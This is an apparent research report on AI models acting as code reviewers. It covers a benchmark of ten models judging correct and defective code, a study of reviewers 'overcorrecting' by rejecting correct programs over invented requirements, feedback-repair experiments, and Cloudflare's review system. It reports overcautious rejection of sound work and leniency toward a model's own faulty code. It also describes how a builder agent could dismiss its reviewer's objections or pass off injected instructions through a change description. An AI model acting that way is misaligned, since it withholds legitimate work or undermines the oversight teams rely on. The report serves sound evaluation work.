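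A blocking verdict prevents the builder from ignoring a review. It also stops sound work when the reviewer mistakenly rejects it, so its value depends on how well the reviewer can tell sound work from defective work.

### Ten models judge finished code

Cuadron and Gupta tested this with their benchmark, BOBA-Bench. It has 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests, drawn from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. An agent handles each request in a fresh conversation and builds on the code left from its earlier requests. Hidden tests check the code after every request, but the agent never learns the results.

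On average, ten models completed 95% of requests when they took them one at a time, but only 51% of chains. The agents ran tests before 97% of submissions, but passing those tests was little evidence that the work was right. Submissions that followed a passing run failed the hidden tests 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% of all submissions.

To see whether a reviewer could catch these failures, the researchers took 109 wrong implementations from each of the ten models. They paired each one with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model, which made 2,180 items. All ten models judged every item, including their own work, without being told which model had written it. Each review took place in a fresh container where the reviewer could write and run tests, with a limit of 60 model calls and 45 minutes of running commands. The reviewer could accept, reject or abstain.

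| Reviewer | Wrong work accepted | Correct work rejected | Youden's J |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 88.9% | 2.8% | 0.08 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.9% | 1.2% | 0.05 |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% | 0.04 |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4% | 3.5% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 1.6% | 0.03 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 0.01 |
| GPT-6.1 | 41.6% | 57.1% | 0.01 |
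| GLM-5.3 | 94.4% | 1.2% | 0.01 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 90.5% | 1.2% | −0.02 |

Seven lenient reviewers accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong work, and the three strict ones, all GPT models, rejected 41% to 58% of the correct work. Overall, the verdicts were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The last column puts strict and lenient reviewers on one scale:

Youden's J = share of wrong work rejected + share of correct work accepted − 1

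A perfect reviewer scores 1. A reviewer that accepts everything scores 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, and so does one that rejects everything or flips a coin. Opus 5.5, the best of the ten, rejected 23% of the wrong work and accepted 92% of the correct work, for a J of 0.15. The invented reviewer from the start of this report, which caught 15 of 20 defective changes and passed 70 of 80 sound ones, would score 0.63. (GLM-5.3-Flash falls below zero because a review without a decision counts against the reviewer.)

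With the same mix of 20 defective and 80 sound changes, Opus 5.5 would accept about 15 of the defective ones and 74 of the sound ones. About 83% of the accepted changes would be sound, a verifier gain of 3 points. GPT-6 Astra would accept only 8 defective changes, but it would also reject 47 sound ones, and its verifier gain would be less than half a point.

The pairs also suggest why the strict reviewers did so badly. GPT-6 Astra rejected the wrong implementation and accepted its correct twin in 8.6% of pairs. Its overall rates imply that it did the reverse in about 7% and gave both implementations the same verdict in the remaining 84%. If the two verdicts in a pair were unrelated, they would match only about half the time. GPT-6 Astra's verdict therefore depended much more on the request than on whether the code was right. This may be because it interpreted some requests in a way that did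 not match the hidden tests and rejected every implementation that did not fit its interpretation.

#### Own work and other models' work

Each of the three GPT reviewers accepted 68% to 82% of its own wrong implementations, compared with 37% to 52% of other models'. If we count only false acceptances, reviewing another model's work looks better by at least 30 percentage points.

But each GPT reviewer also rejected a smaller share of its own correct implementations (14% to 34%) than of other models' (45% to 61%). So GPT models were stricter with other models' code, but not much better at telling correct code from incorrect code. Greater strictness could also explain GPT-5's twenty-fold ratio in the study by Pombal and colleagues, which counted only false acceptances.

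Claude Opus 5.5 showed a smaller difference, accepting 91% of its own wrong work and 75% of other models'. The difference was about five points each for Opus 5 and GLM-5.3, and the other four reviewers showed no clear difference. The "other models" include some from the reviewer's own family, so these figures do not show the effect of using a reviewer from a different family.

#### Tests that missed the fault

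Being able to run code did not make these reviewers reliable. Their tests ran and exercised the code in 94% to 98% of reviews, and counting only those reviews changed no rate by more than two percentage points. The tests seldom checked the right thing. Opus 5.5 did best, but its tests failed the wrong implementation and passed its correct counterpart in only 12.8% of pairs. No other model's tests did so in more than 8.2%.

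Tests that a reviewer writes can also reject good code. In a smaller experiment, Cuadron and Gupta had four models write tests from the specification alone, then ran the tests on the original developers' correct code. Between 44% and 70% of the test suites rejected it. So a failing test is strong evidence of a bug only if the specification clearly requires the behaviour it checks.

Every reviewer in the experiment could run code, so the experiment cannot measure how much running code helped. It does show that a sandbox is of little use to a reviewer that does not know what to test.

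### Why other benchmarks report better reviewers

These results seem hard to reconcile with the benchmark of real bugs, where Opus 5 found 72% of them. One difference in scoring is that the benchmark contained only defective changes, so a reviewer never had to decide whether a change was good enough to accept. A reviewer can notice a problem and still approve the change, as Haiku 5.5 often did in the experiment on Django patches.

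That Django experiment is a closer comparison, because it also required a verdict, included correct work, let reviewers run tests and used Opus 5.5. At high effort, Opus rejected 30 of 55 wrong patches and accepted 33 of 35 correct ones, for a J of about 0.49, compared with 0.15 on BOBA-Bench at the same effort.

The pairing may explain part of this gap. BOBA-Bench has one right and one wrong answer to every request, both by the same model, so a reviewer gains nothing by guessing that hard requests usually have wrong answers. The Django patches could not all be paired this way because more of them were wrong than correct. Django is also one of the best-known Python projects, while the median BOBA-Bench project has 46 stars on GitHub, a rough measure of popularity.

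**Some faults were invisible without the earlier requests.** One BOBA-Bench project, cleo, is a library for building command-line programs. Request 8 asked for three decorators, which are markers that a programmer can attach to a function, and specified that either of two of them should register the function as a command when used alone. Request 9 asked that the decorators also work in combination. GPT-5.6 handled request 9 in a new conversation, looked through the history and found that the decorators were new. It concluded that there was "no earlier decorator contract to preserve". Its rewrite made the combination work, but the decorators no longer worked alone.

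The one new test for request 9 passed, but two tests from request 8 failed. A reviewer who had only request 9 would have had little reason to object. In 38.5% of the cases where a chain first went wrong, the new feature likewise passed all its tests and only earlier behaviour broke. A reviewer therefore needs the earlier requirements that still apply, and preferably their tests, as well as the latest request.

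Some of the labels may also be unfair to the reviewers. In Cuadron and Gupta's analysis of all 4,787 failures from the ten models' first attempts, an AI judge attributed 795 (17%) to hidden tests that were stricter than the specification or conflicted with it. If the same share applied to the reviewed items, a perfect reviewer would still have rejected 83% of the work labeled wrong, while the lenient models rejected at most 23%.

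Other benchmarks give the reviewer a clearer standard. In *SWE Refactor Bench*, the rewritten program had to behave exactly like the original, so the reviewer could run both and compare. Faults planted in short programs are even easier to check for, because the full requirement and code fit on a page. BOBA-Bench more closely resembles the situation of a team that gives an agent a series of tasks and has no reference version for comparison.

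### When reviewers reject sound code

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* calls the tendency to reject correct code "overcorrection". The five models it tested rejected more correct programs when the prompt asked for an explanation and a fix as well as a verdict. The increase was largest for GPT-4o. On HumanEval, a collection of short Python functions, the share of correct programs it rejected rose from 26.2% to 73.2%. On MBPP, another such collection, the share rose from 35.9% to 87.9%.

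The longer prompts did catch more faults, but they could also cause many more false rejections. Asking GPT-4o for an explanation and a fix cut its false acceptances on MBPP from 19 to almost none but raised its false rejections from 184 to 451. Gemini 2.0 Flash changed much less, and Mistral Small became less strict on both collections when asked for an explanation.

The reasons models gave for 4,190 false rejections were mostly claims about the program's behaviour, not its style. Of these rejections, 48% alleged faulty logic, often without giving an input that would show the fault. Another 14% relied on an invented requirement, 13% made claims about boundary cases, and 12% misread the specification. Farrag later found real faults in many of the supposedly correct programs, so some of these objections were probably right. Farrag also found a much smaller prompt effect in newer models, but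 the strictness of the GPT reviewers on BOBA-Bench suggests that newer models still have the problem.

A reviewer can correctly reject a program but misdiagnose the fault, and a builder that relies on the diagnosis may then repair the wrong thing. When models rightly rejected a faulty program, their explanation matched the symptom, such as a wrong output, in at least 91% of cases in every test, but it matched the kind of fault in only 38% to 75%. One faulty program was supposed to count the digits of a number by removing them one at a time until the number reached 0, but its loop stopped at 12. The model correctly said that the output would be wrong, but blamed missing logic instead of the wrong value.

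#### Running the proposed fix

The same study tested a filter that ran code to counter overcorrection. When a model rejected a program and proposed a fix, the filter ran both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests GPT-4o had written from the specification. If the original passed and the fix either behaved identically or failed, the filter overturned the rejection. If the original failed and the fix passed, the filter upheld the rejection. If both failed, the filter fell back on the benchmark's tests and let the model judge again, up to twice.

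| Programs | Correct programs rejected, before the filter | After the filter |
|---|---:|---:|
| HumanEval | 54.8% | 16.3% |
| MBPP | 69.0% | 28.9% |
| QuixBugs | 51.0% | 24.0% |

These are averages over the five models. False acceptances usually rose, by at most 2.5 points.

This compares verdicts with and without execution fairly directly, but it overstates what a real team would gain. The filter used the benchmark's own tests, which the "correct" programs were supposed to pass, so it had something close to an answer key. If those tests missed a real fault, the filter could also overturn a correct rejection. A team with weaker tests would overturn fewer wrong rejections, more correct ones, or both.

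The method still suggests a sensible condition for blocking a merge. A team can require the reviewer to give an input on which the program fails and cite the part of the specification it violates, rather than accept "the logic is wrong". In the cache example, the reviewer would have to show user 7 at one company receiving another company's data.

### What a correct verdict is worth

BOBA-Bench's second experiment replaced the unreliable reviewer with one that was always right. Whenever any of the chain's hidden tests failed after a request, the agent received a message saying only that outside verification had failed. It then had one round of repair in a fresh conversation before the next request. There was no repair round after the last request.

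This raised average chain completion from 51% to 59%. The gain ranged from 1 point for GPT-5.6 to 22 points for GLM-5.3, and was statistically clear for seven of the ten models. Repairs also added 3 to 9 points to the share of chains in which a passing test later broke, perhaps because the agent had to fix code that it no longer remembered writing.

The message seems to matter more than the fresh conversation. In an earlier version of the experiment, Cuadron and Gupta restarted three models on the same broken code without a message, and this did not help them with the next request. Repair did make a large difference. The agent failed the next request about as often after a failure it had repaired as after a success, but two to seven times as often after a failure it had not repaired, though some of that gap arises because easier failures are also easier to repair.

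**Naming the failing tests helped much more than repeating that something was wrong.** Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 16.8% of its failures after one message saying only that something was wrong, and 28.8% after up to four such messages. It repaired 44.5% after a single message that named the failing tests. The corresponding figures for GPT-6.1 were 12.6%, 14.4% and 37.1%. Naming the tests also led to bigger edits, which broke other tests in about 12% of repair rounds, compared with 5% to 7% when the message didn't name them.

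A real reviewer would send false alarms too. On 100 chains, Cuadron and Gupta had the checker reject some correct work at random while still catching every real failure. These runs kept each chain in one conversation and counted it as complete only if every request passed, so the figures are not comparable with the 51% and 59%:

| Checker | GPT-5.6, chains completed | GPT-6 Astra, chains completed |
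|---|---:|---:|
| None | 44% | 49% |
| Always right | 60% | 64% |
| Rejects 1 in 10 correct submissions | 58% | 64% |
| Rejects 1 in 2 correct submissions | 47% | 53% |

Occasional false alarms did little harm because the agents usually left the work in a passing state. When half of the correct submissions triggered false alarms, most of the gain disappeared, and the agents used about a third of their model calls on unnecessary repairs.

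As reviewers, the three GPT models rejected correct work at roughly this rate and missed 40% to 55% of the wrong work. A team that let one of them send work back automatically would therefore probably gain very little on tasks like these. The lenient reviewers would cause few false alarms but leave most failures unrepaired.

The verdicts here could always be correct only because the hidden tests existed. But the message requires no technical knowledge, and a person who tries the feature before asking for the next one can often write it. Saying which action failed and what happened instead gives nearly the same information as naming the test.

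### A production design

Cloudflare had to decide all these permissions for the system that reviews its engineers' code. Each specialised reviewer works in a separate session and starts from files that list the changes. It can also open any source file and search the codebase. It marks each finding as critical, a warning or a suggestion, and the coordinator can check uncertain findings against the source code. Cloudflare doesn't describe any reviewer running the program or its tests.

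The system doesn't show the reviewers automatically generated files, except those that change a database's structure, which are too risky to skip. It also leaves out lock files, which record the exact versions of the outside packages a program uses. This saves tokens, but an unwanted package change could get past the reviewers.

The coordinator's verdict follows fixed rules:

| Findings | Effect on the merge |
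|---|---|
| None, or only suggestions | Approve |
| Some warnings but no risk to the live service | Approve with comments |
| Several warnings that suggest a pattern of risk | Withdraw any earlier approval |
| A critical finding or a risk to the live service | Block |

Cloudflare designed these rules to favour approval, and the reviewers report only about 1.2 findings per review. Between 10 March and 9 April 2026, the system ran 131,246 reviews on 48,095 proposed changes. Engineers used the "break glass" override 288 times, on 0.6% of the changes. This low rate suggests that the blocks were tolerable, but it does not show that they were correct, because engineers may comply with a mistaken finding when that is quicker than arguing. It also gives no information about the defects that the system approved.

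For changes of ten lines or fewer, the system normally uses the coordinator and one general reviewer, at an average cost of $0.20. It uses the full set of specialists for changes of more than 100 lines, at $1.68, and for any change to a security-sensitive file, regardless of size. In the cache example, a one-line fix to the key might get only the light review, unless the file's name suggested that it dealt with security.

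The builder can still influence the reviewer through text. Cloudflare's coordinator prompt includes the description of the change, with tags marking where each part begins and ends. Cloudflare strips any such tags from the description itself so that an author can't use them to pass off new instructions as part of the system's own prompt. But a confident, mistaken explanation in the description could still persuade the reviewer.

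A developer can also bypass the reviewer by answering a finding with "won't fix" or "acknowledged", because the system then treats the finding as resolved. That is reasonable when the developer is a person who takes responsibility for the decision. If a coding agent could post the same reply from the developer's account, the builder could dismiss its own reviewer's objections, which separation of duties is meant to prevent. A team that copies this design for agents should reserve both the reply and the override for people.

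Cloudflare says its reviewers regularly struggle with faults that depend on precise timing and with effects on other systems. If a change alters the format of data that one service sends to three others, a reviewer can point out the new format but cannot confirm that all three can read it. A different model with the same permissions would have the same problem. The reviewer would need access to the code of the other services, or a test that runs all four together.
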